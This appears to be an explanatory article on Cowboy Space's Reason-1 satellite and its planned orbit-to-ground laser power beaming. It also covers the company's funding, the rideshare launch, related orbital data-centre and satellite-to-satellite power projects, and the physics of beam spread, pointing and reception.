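# Cowboy Space's Reason-1 satellite and the company's plans for power and data centres in orbit

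## What are Cowboy Space and Reason-1?

Reason-1 is the first satellite of Cowboy Space, a start-up in San Carlos, California. A SpaceX rocket carried the small test craft into low Earth orbit on 1 October 2026. It is designed to collect sunlight, turn it into electricity and send some of that energy to a receiver on the ground by laser. The laser is "kilowatt-class", meaning its light output is of the order of 1,000 watts. In its launch announcement, Cowboy Space called the mission a demonstration of "the first laser power beaming from orbit to Earth". The rocket carried satellites for many customers, and Cosmic Log, a space news site, lists a prototype for Google's planned data-centre constellation among them.

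The launch did not show that the satellite can send power to the ground. To do that, the satellite has to charge itself, find a receiver while moving at more than seven kilometres a second, and hold a beam on it. The receiver then has to turn the light back into a measurable amount of electricity. Even a complete success would be small in scale. *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo* (Reim, 2025) described the planned satellite as "subscale" and put the company's target at about one kilowatt.

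The company's larger plans now centre on a rocket called Big Iron. Woodburn (2026) reported in *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* that the company unveiled it on 26 October 2026, and that its upper stage (the part that carries the payload into orbit) is meant to stay in orbit as a data centre.

### Watts, sunlight and orbits

A watt measures how fast energy flows, and a watt-hour is the amount of energy one watt delivers in an hour. A 1,000-watt heater running for an hour uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour. The average American home used 893 kilowatt-hours a month in 2020, according to ABI Research's *Caltech Satellite Beams Energy to Space and Earth*. That is an average of about 1.2 kilowatts, so a steady kilowatt would nearly power one such home.

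A single satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in minutes, so it cannot give one place a steady kilowatt. If it delivered a full kilowatt to a receiver for ten minutes, the receiver would collect about 170 watt-hours, roughly what the average American house uses in eight minutes. A kilowatt-class laser would deliver less, because "kilowatt" refers to the power of the light leaving the satellite, and some of that is lost on the way down and in the receiver. Cowboy Space's planned data centres are much larger, at about one megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) each, which is the average demand of some 800 such houses.

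Solar panels can collect more energy in orbit than on the ground, mainly because they get strong sunlight for more of the time. Panels on the ground lose output to night, clouds and low winter sun. Sunlight is also stronger in orbit. Irradiance, the power of light falling on each square metre, is about 1,360 watts above the atmosphere and about 1,000 watts at the ground under a clear midday sky. That gain of about a third is useful but would hardly justify a launch by itself.

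In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Philip Johnston, chief executive of the orbital data centre start-up Starcloud, puts the combined advantage at about eight times the energy output. Johnston has a commercial interest in the figure, but it is easy to check. A panel in orbit that always faces the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre day and night, eight times the 170 or so received by a panel on the ground that averages a sixth of full sunlight over the year. A ground panel in a good desert, on a mount that follows the Sun, may average more than a quarter of full sunlight, which would reduce the advantage to about five times.

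Johnston's figure also depends on the orbit. Satellites in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km, circle the Earth in roughly 90 minutes to two hours, and most pass through its shadow on every lap. At 550 km, a lap takes 96 minutes, 35 of them in darkness, according to Undecided's *why space based solar isnt entirely stupid*, an explainer on the company's original plan. The satellite is therefore in sunlight less than two-thirds of the time, which on its own would cut an eightfold advantage to about five. The company planned to put batteries on its satellites so they could keep sending power while in shadow.

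The dawn-dusk orbit runs nearly over the poles and follows the line between day and night, so the satellite is in sunlight almost all the time. An orbit would normally drift out of this alignment as the Earth travels around the Sun. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and at the right height and tilt, the pull of the bulge turns the orbit by about one degree a day, which keeps it aligned. This orbit limits when a company can supply power to customers on the ground, because the satellite passes over most places at around six in the morning and six in the evening, local time.

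### Sending energy down, or using it up there

Space-based solar power means collecting sunlight in orbit and sending the energy to users on the ground. This transmission, called power beaming, can use microwaves or a laser. Microwaves pass through cloud, and researchers at the California Institute of Technology have already used them to send energy from a small test satellite. However, all beams spread as they travel, an effect called diffraction, which increases with wavelength and decreases with the size of the transmitter. Microwaves typically have wavelengths of centimetres, while the near-infrared laser light that Cowboy Space uses has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre. A microwave system therefore needs a very large antenna in orbit, a very large receiving field, or both, whereas a laser can work with equipment that fits on a small satellite and a compact ground station.

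Clouds would block the laser, because near-infrared light does not get through them. ISS Tracker's *Overview Energy demonstrates technologies for space solar power* notes this limitation for Overview Energy, which has a similar approach and proposes a network of receivers so that one or more will usually have a clear sky. The limitation casts doubt on an earlier claim by Cowboy Space. In a release quoted in Dinner's *Startup announces 'Galactic Brain' project to put AI data centers in orbit*, the company said it expected power beaming to be "dramatically more reliable than current solar power generation on the ground". A beam from orbit can arrive at night, when ground panels produce nothing, but under a thick overcast a single receiver gets no power while an ordinary solar panel still produces a little. The claim could therefore only hold for a large system with many satellites and either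 many receivers or a good deal of storage.

Satellites can also send power to each other in space, where there is no weather. The start-up Mantis wants satellites in near-constant sunlight to supply others passing through the Earth's shadow, according to Optics & Photonics News' *startup aims to beam laser power to satellites in eclipse*.

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of them, that runs computing jobs for customers on solar power. The chips use the electricity where the panels produce it, so only data has to travel to and from the ground. Starcloud has done this on a very small scale. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that in the autumn of 2025 the company launched a spacecraft carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, and ran it in space.

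An orbital data centre uses its own electricity, so it doesn't need to beam power to Earth. Cowboy Space nevertheless presents Reason-1 as a test of technologies central to its data centres, and this is partly justified. Both kinds of satellite need solar arrays, power electronics and a way to get rid of heat, and precise laser pointing is useful for sending data as well as energy. But testing the ground receiver, and most of what happens to the beam on its way there, isn't relevant to a data centre in orbit. A working power link would therefore matter rather more to the company's first business plan than to its present one.

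### From Aetherflux to Cowboy Space

Baiju Bhatt, Cowboy Space's founder and chief executive, co-founded Robinhood with Vlad Tenev in 2013. Its app became popular by letting people trade shares without paying commission. Bhatt started Cowboy Space in 2024 under the name Aetherflux. The company came out of stealth that October, and Bhatt initially funded it himself, according to *Aetherflux*, Ahmad's (2026) profile for the Space Frontier Foundation.

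The plan at the time was a constellation of small satellites that would send power by infrared laser to portable receivers. Ahmad lists the intended users as military forward bases, humanitarian aid zones and remote research stations, where fuel is expensive or dangerous to deliver. In February 2025 the US Defense Department's Operational Energy Capability Improvement Fund, which pays for new ways of supplying energy to the armed forces, backed the project.

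Aetherflux then raised $50 million in its Series A, a start-up's first large funding round, on 2 April 2025. Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M* calls it the company's first outside investment. The venture capital firm Index Ventures led the round. By mid-2025 Aetherflux had about 30 engineers, and by January 2026 it had tested laser power beaming in the laboratory and at ground ranges. It had also added a data-centre project, the Galactic Brain, and planned to launch the first commercial unit by early 2027.

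On 11 May 2026 the company changed its name to Cowboy Space Corporation and announced a $275 million Series B. Bhatt told Payload that most of the business would shift to a launch vehicle and to computing in orbit. The company expects demand from AI to outgrow what sites on the ground can supply. The plan still includes satellites that collect solar power.

Index Ventures again led the round, which valued the company at $2 billion. The new investors were IVP, Blossom Capital and SAIC, a large US government contractor. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, the climate-technology fund that Bill Gates founded, put in more money, as did Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Construct Capital, Interlagos and Bhatt himself.

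Accounts of Cowboy Space's total funding differ slightly. Bhatt put it at around $365 million, according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets with orbital data center upper*, while SiliconANGLE's *Cowboy Space raises $275M to build orbital AI data centers* (2026) gives $355 million of outside funding. Both could be right if the $10 million difference is Bhatt's own early money. The two named rounds add up to only $325 million, so a fair amount came from outside them. Ahmad had already put the total at $90 million in January, $40 million more than the Series A.

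The company is still small for what it proposes to build. a16z's *Cowboy Space Corporation*, a recruiting page from the investor Andreessen Horowitz, lists between 51 and 200 staff and 68 open jobs. The company has its headquarters in San Carlos and opened a Seattle office in early 2026 for satellite design and rocket engineering. In May it told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it expected the office to start with 40 to 60 people. The office's leaders are David Larson, who worked on satellites at SpaceX and Amazon, and Warren Lamont, who came from Blue Origin and IonQ and runs propulsion. The company has also hired a global head of sales for its data-centre business, although it is still far from having a data centre to sell.

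The largest site is in Kent, about 20 miles south of Seattle, where Cowboy Space is leasing a 291,035-square-foot (about 27,000-square-metre) former Costco distribution centre. It intends to turn the building into a factory for space and rocket hardware. GeekWire reported the deal in September 2026, mostly from a statement by Newmark, the property broker that arranged it. Newmark expects the factory to add 300 jobs, which would more than double the company's workforce. At the time of the report, Cowboy Space was advertising 46 positions in Kent.

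### What the funding says about the technology

In Cowboy Space's announcement of its Series B, Jan Hammer, a partner at Index Ventures, gave two reasons for the firm's investment. The first was timing. Hammer said demand for AI computing and energy is starting to exceed what infrastructure on the ground can support. The second was Bhatt, whom Hammer credited with a "proven track record of reimagining massive markets" and a lifelong passion for physics. Neither reason included a claim about how much power the laser can deliver, what a data centre in orbit would cost, or whether the rocket will work, though Index may well have examined the engineering closely in private.

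Investors agreed the funding round's $2 billion price about five months before Reason-1 flew, so it cannot reflect any result from orbit. Most of the business was also moving to rockets and computing, so they were not mainly investing in a power-beaming company.

Investors could have accepted a $2 billion valuation even if they thought Cowboy Space would probably fail. Venture funds expect many of their companies to fail and rely on large returns from a few to make up for the losses. If an investor believed that Cowboy Space would be worth $40 billion if everything worked and nothing if it didn't, a 5 per cent chance of success would justify the price, leaving aside the years of waiting and the dilution from further funding rounds. The $2 billion figure is also an extrapolation, because it applies the price of the newly bought shares to the whole company. Those shares make up between 12 and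 14 per cent of it, depending on whether the $2 billion includes the new money. Late investors in start-ups commonly have the right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company does badly, which makes their shares worth more than the rest.

Index had been an investor for a year and could see test results that outsiders could not. Its decision to lead a second, much larger round suggests that it found nothing in them to put it off. Existing investors also have a motive to support a higher price, since it raises the value of what they already hold. IVP, Blossom Capital and SAIC had no earlier stake and paid the new price anyway, although they too may have been investing for the sake of the rocket and the data centres.

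The money lets the company pay engineers, fit out a factory and test engines. Lamont hopes to fire the first engine in 2027 under a deal to use NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. The first satellite is better evidence of competence than the valuation. In April 2025 the company said it would attempt an orbital demonstration in 2026, and Reason-1 flew in October 2026. Many space start-ups miss their first date by years. Meeting it shows that Cowboy Space can get hardware built and onto a rocket, but it doesn't show that the laser link works.

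## What flew with Reason-1 on 1 October 2026?

Reason-1 went into orbit on Transporter-18, a rideshare launch, in which many customers' satellites share one rocket. The Falcon 9 lifted off from Space Launch Complex 4 East at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California at 11:32 a.m. local time, according to NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026). *SpaceX Transporter-18 to carry three Canadian satellites* (Boucher, 2026) had listed the launch window as opening at 11:18, 14 minutes earlier.

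The rocket carried 130 payloads, including three small spacecraft with NASA support, two satellites that track methane leaks for the Montreal company GHGSat, and the first satellite of another Canadian company, NordSpace. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*, counts Cowboy Space's first satellite among the 130. Boucher wrote that four orbital transfer vehicles, small tugs that carry satellites onward, would release 41 of the payloads some time after reaching orbit.

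All 130 payloads reached their planned orbit, according to *スペースX、ライドシェアミッション「Transporter-18」の打ち上げを実施 130のペイロードを軌道投入* (2026), a report from the Japanese space news site sorae. That includes Reason-1, but the report is weaker evidence than a radio signal from the satellite, because a payload can reach orbit and then fail to separate or switch on.

NASA gives the destination only as low Earth orbit. Transporter flights normally go to a near-polar orbit that keeps a fixed angle to the Sun. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, places Google's satellite, which was on the same flight, over Svalbard, far inside the Arctic Circle, which is consistent with such an orbit. The launch time gives a fair idea of the angle, because a rocket normally takes off into the plane of its orbit, and satellites in this kind of orbit keep crossing the launch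 site's latitude at about the same solar time. The rocket left Vandenberg at 11:32 local time, or about 10:30 solar time.

If that reasoning is right, the satellites pass over most places in mid-morning and again in the late evening. They spend roughly a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, unlike satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit, which get almost constant sunlight. Reason-1 would need its batteries to send power on an evening pass.

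### Three separate experiments

Rideshare customers book space on the rocket from SpaceX or through a broker, and they need no other connection to each other. Мискевич, in *SpaceX запустила спутники для космических дата-центров и энергосетей*, a report for the Russian magazine TechInsider, singles out three of the satellites, names a different owner for each, and mentions no cooperation between the owners. Google's partner on its satellite is Planet, which photographs the Earth from orbit.

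The three companies belong to the same small field. Google wants to run AI chips in orbit, the start-up Star Catcher wants to send power from one satellite to another, and Cowboy Space wants to send power from orbit to the ground.

| Satellite | Builder | Main hardware | What would count as success | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher prototype | Google, with Planet | Four AI chips; up to 1 kilowatt of solar power | The chips keep computing correctly through heat, cold and radiation | First AI response, announced on 30 October |
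| Protostar | Star Catcher | A power laser and a small satellite to release as its target | The target's solar panels produce measurable power from the beam, in line with predictions | In orbit; power test still ahead on 2 October |
| Reason-1 | Cowboy Space | Solar array and kilowatt-class laser, with a receiver on the ground | The receiver produces a measurable amount of electricity from the beam | In orbit |

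### Google's design for a data centre in orbit

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and released a research paper on how such a system might work. Beals (2025), a senior director at Google, summarised the design in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. It consists of constellations of solar-powered satellites carrying tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips that Google designs for AI. Beals cited the same eightfold advantage for solar panels as Starcloud. The satellites would probably fly in the dawn-dusk orbit, which would also reduce the need for heavy batteries, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Project Suncatcher*.

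Google's satellites would fly unusually close together, within about a kilometre of each other, according to Particle.news' *Google Unveils Project Suncatcher to Test Solar-Powered AI Data Centers in Orbit*. A large AI model runs on many chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results. Chips in a building do this over cables, but in orbit Google would use lasers that carry data through open space. Laser light spreads out as it travels because of diffraction, so a more distant receiver would catch less of it and receive less data.

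Satellites can't hold fixed positions beside each other because each follows a slightly different orbit, and small forces such as drag from the thin upper atmosphere gradually disturb the formation. Google simulated clusters at a height of about 650 km and found that modest manoeuvres could hold them together, according to Particle.news's summary of the paper. Google also sent 1.6 terabits (1.6 trillion bits) a second over a short laser link on a laboratory bench. That equipment was stationary, unlike satellites in orbit, and a working data centre would need tens of terabits a second.

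Google also put its Trillium TPU, a chip it designed for data centres on the ground, in a proton beam to test its resistance to radiation. A shielded chip in this orbit should absorb about 0.75 kilorads (a unit of radiation dose) in five years. The memory began to behave irregularly at around 2 kilorads, more than two and a half times that dose. No chip failed outright at doses up to 15 kilorads.

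In the paper, Google concluded cautiously that the core ideas "are not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers", as quoted in Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025). Google listed cooling, fast links to the ground and reliability in orbit as unsolved engineering problems, and it expects the idea to make sense at large scale only if launch prices fall below $200 per kilogram.

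### What the Suncatcher prototype can test

The satellite that flew in October is a modest first step. Мискевич gives its name as Google MVP, presumably after "minimum viable product", the start-up term for the simplest version of something worth trying out. It carries four TPUs of a kind Google already uses in its data centres on the ground. The trip to orbit was part of the test. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) describes about ten minutes of intense vibration and acceleration of up to ten times the force of gravity.

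Google will study how the chips cope with heat and radiation in orbit. Radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory and corrupt data without warning. Stanciuc reports that Google's work on the ground suggested such errors matter less when running a trained model than when training one. A flipped bit may spoil one answer while a model is running, but during training the error can become part of the model and affect everything it does afterwards.

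The prototype satellite generates up to one kilowatt, enough to run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. IT之家's *太空里也能跑AI？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, attributes the short runs to heat as well as power. In a vacuum, a satellite can lose heat only by radiation, and its temperature may still be rising after 20 minutes. Short runs are therefore limited evidence about whether a chip could run continuously in orbit for years.

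The satellite also cannot test how chips share a job, which the whole design depends on, because it runs only one chip at a time. It has no second satellite to fly beside or exchange data with. Google originally planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 and test the chips and the laser links together. It has now flown the chips first. If they hold up, two linked satellites with more power will follow in 2027.

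### The first response from orbit

Google spent about three weeks checking the satellite before sending it a prompt. Engineers powered up the main computer and the tray that holds the TPUs, then ran some early machine-learning tests. In the last week of October, during a pass over a ground station, they asked Gemma 4, a Google model already stored on board, for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU orbiting the Earth. The reply came down over Svalbard: "Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

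The last line was more or less accurate, since the model ran on stored solar energy, according to Omar Sanseviero of Google DeepMind. The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's systems.

*We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) called this the project's "Hello World" milestone, after the simple program beginners write to check that a computer works, and described it as "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit". The word "TPU" is an important qualifier, because Starcloud had already run an earlier Gemma model in orbit on its Nvidia H100 in 2025. GeekWire printed part of that model's greeting, which called the Earth "a fascinating collection of blue and green".

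The haiku shows that a chip survived the launch, drew power, loaded a model and ran it, and that the satellite sent the answer back to Earth. It is a poor test for radiation errors, because a flipped bit might have changed a word without anyone knowing. A better test would run the same calculation thousands of times over several months and compare the results with those from an identical chip on the ground.

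Such data would be useful to Cowboy Space too, if Google publishes it, because the company's planned data centres would also have to keep AI chips cool and working through years of radiation. But each data centre would use about a megawatt, as much power as a thousand of Google's prototypes can generate.

### Protostar and power between satellites

Star Catcher is closer to Cowboy Space's original business. The American start-up has raised $65 million to build what it calls an energy grid in space, according to the British engineering institution IET. Its satellites would concentrate sunlight and convert it into laser light at wavelengths ordinary solar cells absorb well. They would aim the beam at a customer's existing solar panels, so the customer wouldn't need a special receiver.

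Protostar is the first full test of this in orbit. The satellite is meant to release a cubesat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, then find it, follow it and shine a laser on its panels. *SpaceX To Launch Prototype Laser Grid For AI Data Centers In Space* (Leong, 2026) describes the goal as the first measurable transfer of laser power between two autonomous spacecraft. Engineers plan to record how much power the cubesat receives as it drifts away and compare the results with their predictions.

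Those readings will be more useful than a single success at close range. When the cubesat is near, most of the light should land on its panels even if the aim is slightly off. As the distance grows, the beam widens and small pointing errors move it further from the target. If the power falls as predicted, that would suggest Star Catcher understands its beam and can aim it. A sudden drop would suggest a tracking problem.

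Lasers have delivered power in space before, over a very short distance. Antipov (2026), in *Космосу строят первую «электросеть». Энергию спутникам будут передавать лазером*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes a US Naval Research Laboratory experiment on the International Space Station in 2023. It ran for more than 100 days and sent about 1.5 watts across 1.45 metres, with an overall efficiency of about 11 per cent. The transmitter and receiver were in the same piece of equipment, so the beam did not have to be aimed at a separate device.

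In late 2025, Star Catcher tested its pointing and tracking system in orbit with its Sextant Alpha mission, a payload on a Loft Orbital satellite, as The Journal of Space Commerce's *On-Orbit Precision Acquisition and Tracking Demonstrated by Star Catcher* reports. The mission didn't send power to another satellite. Star Catcher has also beamed power to solar panels on the ground, but it has yet to combine tracking and power beaming in space.

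The company claims its beam could raise the output of a satellite's panels by up to ten times. A good panel turns about 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity, or some 400 watts per square metre. Ten times that is 4,000 watts, about three times the power of the sunlight falling on the panel. Solar cells convert laser light of a well-matched wavelength more efficiently than sunlight, but even at 50 per cent efficiency the beam would have to be about six times as strong as sunlight in orbit. The other half of the light would become heat, roughly four times what the panel sheds in ordinary sunlight. An old satellite's panels might not survive that for long, so a smaller boost seems more realistic.

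Star Catcher has signed ten long-term agreements to supply power and collected more than 40 letters of intent, which usually don't commit the signer to buying anything. It hopes to start building its commercial network before the end of the decade.

The day after launch, the power test had yet to take place, according to Antipov (2026) in *Орбитальным дата-центрам готовят лазерную подзарядку из космоса*. Leong had said it would happen later in 2026. As of early December, it is unclear whether Star Catcher has fired the laser at the cubesat.

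Protostar's task is easier in one respect, because its team can start with the target close by and let the distance grow. Reason-1 is always at least the height of its orbit away from its receiver, probably several hundred kilometres, and its beam has to get through the atmosphere. But Cowboy Space's receiver stays in a known place and can be much larger than a cubesat's panels, and engineers can adjust or repair it by hand.

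## How would Reason-1 send solar power to the ground?

Reason-1's solar panels charge a battery, and the battery runs a laser when the satellite passes over its receiver. A telescope sends the laser light down as a nearly parallel beam, and solar cells on the ground turn it back into electricity. Each step loses energy, and published figures for similar equipment suggest that the receiver would produce between 1.5 and 15 per cent of the electricity that the satellite uses for the beam. The range is wide partly because receivers for laser light are still immature, and partly because Cowboy Space has disclosed little about its hardware.

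### What the company has disclosed

Most of the public details come from interviews that Bhatt and his head of engineering, Andrew Yarmola, gave long before the launch. Payload's *Robinhood Cofounder Reveals New Space Solar Power Start-Up* gives the most detail. The first satellite would use Apex's Aries satellite body, or "bus", orbit at about 550 km and carry a kilowatt-class laser. It would beam power for 30 seconds to a minute during each ten-minute pass over the receiver.

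The company bought the bus and built the payload itself, mostly from off-the-shelf parts, according to Freethink's *The billionaire building space lasers to power Earth*. The payload consists of a laser, a telescope, other optics and a pointing mechanism. After the company added data centres to its plans, SpaceNews' *Space-based solar power startup Aetherflux enters orbital data center race* still named Apex as the bus supplier.

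| Part of the link | What the company has said | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite body | Apex Aries | Panel area, battery size, total mass |
| Laser | Kilowatt-class infrared fibre laser | Exact output, wavelength, beam quality |
| Telescope | Built in-house | Aperture (the width of the opening the light leaves by) |
| Orbit | About 550 km planned | Operating height |
| Spot on the ground | 10 m in 2024; "bigger than 10 meters" in 2025 | Measured width |
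| Receiver | A fixed station with solar cells | Location, size, type of cell |

Reports differ on whether the target of about one kilowatt is the power sent or the power received. Reim wrote that the company aimed to transmit that much, while eeNews Europe reported in *50m for space power demo in 2026* that solar panels on the ground would receive up to that much. If eeNews Europe meant a kilowatt of light, the two accounts are close. If it meant a kilowatt of electricity, the laser would probably have to emit about five kilowatts and draw about 13, which is a lot for a satellite of this size.

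Apex's specification page, *LEO Aries*, describes a 125 kg bus that can carry a 100 kg payload on a SpaceX rideshare. The standard version supplies the payload with an average of 175 watts over an orbit, and a high-power version supplies 500. A kilowatt-class laser needs several times as much while it is on, so with either version it would have to run in bursts from a battery.

### From sunlight to a laser beam

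In an interview for *The Robinhood founder who might just revolutionize energy, if he succeeds* (Loizos, 2025), Bhatt said the satellite makes its beam by using electricity from its solar panels to power a set of diodes, which turn the electricity back into light. The light goes into an optical fibre that acts as the laser.

Diodes can be lasers themselves, but high-power diodes produce a messy beam that spreads quickly. A fibre laser feeds their light into a glass fibre containing a small amount of a metal such as ytterbium. The metal absorbs the light and re-emits it as a much cleaner beam, though some energy is lost.

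Engineers have studied similar links for the Moon, where a satellite could power equipment through the two-week night. Sfasciamuro, Matonti and colleagues (2026), in *Design and testing of a laser-based wireless power transmission subsystem*, put the efficiency of the diodes at 50 per cent and that of the fibre at 80 per cent, or 40 per cent for the laser as a whole. They used 36 per cent in their final calculation. Landis (2025), in *Laser Power Beaming for Applications on the Moon*, a design study from NASA's Glenn Research Center, chose a commercial laser that draws 7.8 kilowatts to produce 3 kilowatts, an efficiency of 38 per cent. Other lasers have exceeded 50 per cent, according to Landis.

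At 38 per cent efficiency, a laser that emits one kilowatt draws about 2.6 kilowatts, so a minute of beaming would use 44 watt-hours. The standard Aries supplies its payload with about 280 watt-hours over a 96-minute orbit, which is easily enough for one minute. Five minutes would take nearly 220 watt-hours and leave little for the heaters, computers and pointing system.

The remaining 1.6 kilowatts turn into heat inside the satellite. Payload's article calls this the main technical challenge, but beaming in short bursts makes it much easier. A minute of beaming releases enough heat to warm 20 kg of aluminium by about five degrees Celsius, so the satellite's own metal can absorb it and cool down over the rest of the orbit. After five minutes the same metal would be 27 degrees warmer. That rise would span nearly the whole working range of Landis's water-cooled commercial laser, which has to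 stay between 10 and 40 degrees.

Continuous beaming would require a large radiator. Landis also designed a power station for the surface of the Moon, with a 1.6-kilowatt laser and seven square metres of radiator. Reason-1 also has to avoid getting too cold in the Earth's shadow. Yarmola told Freethink that many components have to stay within a narrow temperature range, and that balancing the heaters against the radiators would be a key challenge.

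### How wide the beam gets

Because of diffraction, even a perfect beam from a round telescope spreads as it travels. On the ground, the width of the spot is:

spot diameter ≈ 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture

The power of the laser makes no difference to the width.

Cowboy Space hasn't published the wavelength or the aperture, so these numbers are only an illustration. Ytterbium lasers commonly emit light at 1,064 nanometres, or 0.000001064 metres. With a telescope 10 cm wide and a distance of 600 km, the formula gives a spot 2.44 × 0.000001064 × 600,000 ÷ 0.1, or about 16 metres, wide. From the planned height of 550 km, the spot would be about 14 metres wide. Shrinking it to 10 metres from that height would require a telescope about 14 cm wide.

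A telescope of this size can fit on a small satellite. eoPortal's *AeroCube OCSD* describes a laser terminal 12.5 cm across that sent data to the ground from the NFIRE satellite. The terminal weighed 35 kg, about a third of what an Aries can carry on a rideshare. Bhatt's 10-metre target is therefore reasonable as far as diffraction is concerned. But the NFIRE terminal emitted only 0.7 watts, so it needed much less power and cooling than a kilowatt laser would.

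Real beams spread faster than the formula gives. Sfasciamuro and colleagues cite an industrial fibre laser that emits up to 20 kilowatts, whose beam spreads about 12 times as fast as a perfect one. Through the 10 cm telescope in the example above, its spot would be more than 180 metres wide. Engineers can avoid most of this extra spread with a single-mode laser, whose fibre is so thin that light can travel through it in only one pattern. Single-mode lasers of about a kilowatt are ordinary industrial products, but more powerful ones are harder to design because so much light heats and distorts the thin fibre.

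The same problem affects Landis's design. The formula gives a spot about three metres wide from a 1.4-metre mirror, but the beam of the commercial laser in the study spreads at least six times as fast as a perfect one. The real spot would be several times wider unless the engineers chose a laser whose beam spreads less. Beam quality matters as much as telescope size for Reason-1, and Cowboy Space has not disclosed either figure.

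The light reaching the ground would be weak. One kilowatt spread evenly over a circle 10 metres wide, an area of about 79 square metres, comes to 13 watts per square metre, about 1 per cent of full sunlight. At an efficiency of 40 per cent, a one-square-metre panel would produce about five watts of electricity. A round receiver five metres wide would cover a quarter of the circle and produce about 100 watts, and one that filled the circle would produce 400 watts. These figures exclude losses in the air.

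The beam is brightest in the middle and fades towards the edge. The formula gives the width of the bright central disc, which contains about 84 per cent of the light. In the 16-metre example, a receiver 10 metres wide would cover only 41 per cent of the spot's area but catch about three-quarters of the light, provided the beam stayed centred on it.

### Keeping the beam on the receiver

From 600 km away, a 10-metre receiver appears about 17 microradians (millionths of a radian) wide, roughly the width of a fingernail seen from nearly a kilometre away. The satellite moves at about 7.5 km a second, so if the beam's steering froze for a thousandth of a second, the spot would slide more than seven metres across the ground.

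The bus can't aim this precisely by itself. Apex says the standard Aries points to within 430 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and a precision version to within 80. At 600 km, an error of 80 arcseconds moves the spot by about 230 metres. The payload has to aim more than 20 times as precisely as that to hit the receiver, and about 100 times as precisely to keep the beam centred to within a couple of metres.

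Engineers usually point the beam in stages. In the design by Sfasciamuro and colleagues, the satellite turns roughly towards the target, a motorised mount then turns the telescope, and a small, fast mirror makes the final corrections. The mirror also has to cancel jitter, the small vibrations from moving parts such as the spinning wheels that turn the satellite. Freethink reports that Reason-1's payload includes a pointing mechanism, but doesn't explain how it works.

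The satellite also needs a way to check that its beam is on target, and Landis compared several. In one, the satellite widens its beam to 200 metres and sweeps it over the area where the receiver should be. A light sensor on the receiver sends a radio signal when the beam crosses it, and the satellite narrows the beam step by step. Sensors around the edge of the receiver then show which way the beam is drifting. The radio signals arrive too slowly to correct for jitter, so the satellite itself has to be very steady.

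A faster method is to put a small laser on the ground as a beacon. Landis proposed a seven-watt laser whose beam spreads enough for the satellite to find it easily. The satellite receives the beacon through the same telescope that sends the power, so it can detect its own jitter and correct it immediately. The beacon uses a different wavelength from the power beam so that the satellite can separate the two.

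When the satellite is overhead, it has to aim the power beam about 30 metres to one side of where the beacon appears to be. Light takes two thousandths of a second to travel 600 km, and the satellite moves 15 metres relative to the ground while the beacon's light travels up and another 15 while the power beam travels down. The total is three times the width of the receiver, so a beam aimed straight back at the beacon would miss. The correction is easy to calculate, and satellites that send data by laser already make it.

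Cowboy Space hasn't said whether Reason-1 uses a beacon. Ahmad wrote that the company designs its satellites to lock only onto verified ground stations, which suggests that the stations send some kind of signal. The lock is also a safety measure, since it should keep the beam from reaching anywhere else.

### The short pass

A satellite in low orbit is above the horizon for about ten minutes on a good pass, but much of that time is of little use. When the satellite is only 10 degrees above the horizon, it is about 1,800 km from the receiver, more than three times as far as when it is overhead. The beam's spot on the ground is then more than three times as wide, and it is longer still in one direction because the beam arrives at a slant. The light also passes through several times as much air.

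Even on a pass directly overhead, a satellite at 550 km stays more than 60 degrees above the horizon for only about 80 seconds, which fits the company's plan to beam for 30 seconds to a minute. In a minute, a one-kilowatt laser sends out 17 watt-hours of light. Five minutes would give 83 watt-hours before any loss, but the satellite would have to start and finish beaming while low in the sky and about twice as far away.

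Most passes are also off to one side and never get that high. A polar orbit brings Reason-1 within sight of a given station several times a day, but only a few passes a week will go nearly overhead. The team will have to wait for one with a clear sky.

### Cloud and moving air

Thick cloud stops the beam entirely, as it does for the similar system that ISS Tracker described. Clear air lets through about three-quarters of sunlight when the Sun is high, counting all wavelengths together. Air is more transparent at around 1,064 nanometres, so a reasonable estimate is that 75 to 90 per cent of the beam would get through from a satellite high in the sky, with haze at the lower end. When the satellite is 30 degrees above the horizon, the light passes through twice as much air as it would from directly overhead, which would reduce 85 per cent to 72.

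Turbulence makes the beam's spot on the ground only slightly wider. Pockets of warm and cool air bend light slightly, which is why stars twinkle, but nearly all of this air is in the last 20 km or so of the beam's path, so the light has little distance left in which to drift off course. The beacon sent up from the ground is affected more, because its light passes through the turbulence first and the errors grow over hundreds of kilometres, but it only has to be visible.

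Turbulence makes bright and dark patches of light move across the receiver many times a second. This reduces the receiver's output because engineers wire solar cells together in strings, and the dimmest cell in a string limits the current from all of them. The beam causes the same problem because its centre is brighter than its edges. Landis's solution was to give each group of cells its own electronics, so that a dim group doesn't reduce the output of a bright one.

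### Turning the light back into electricity

Solar cells can convert laser light more efficiently than sunlight because a laser has a single wavelength, and engineers can choose a cell material that suits it. Landis assumed an efficiency of about 50 per cent, and Sfasciamuro and colleagues assumed about 40 per cent.

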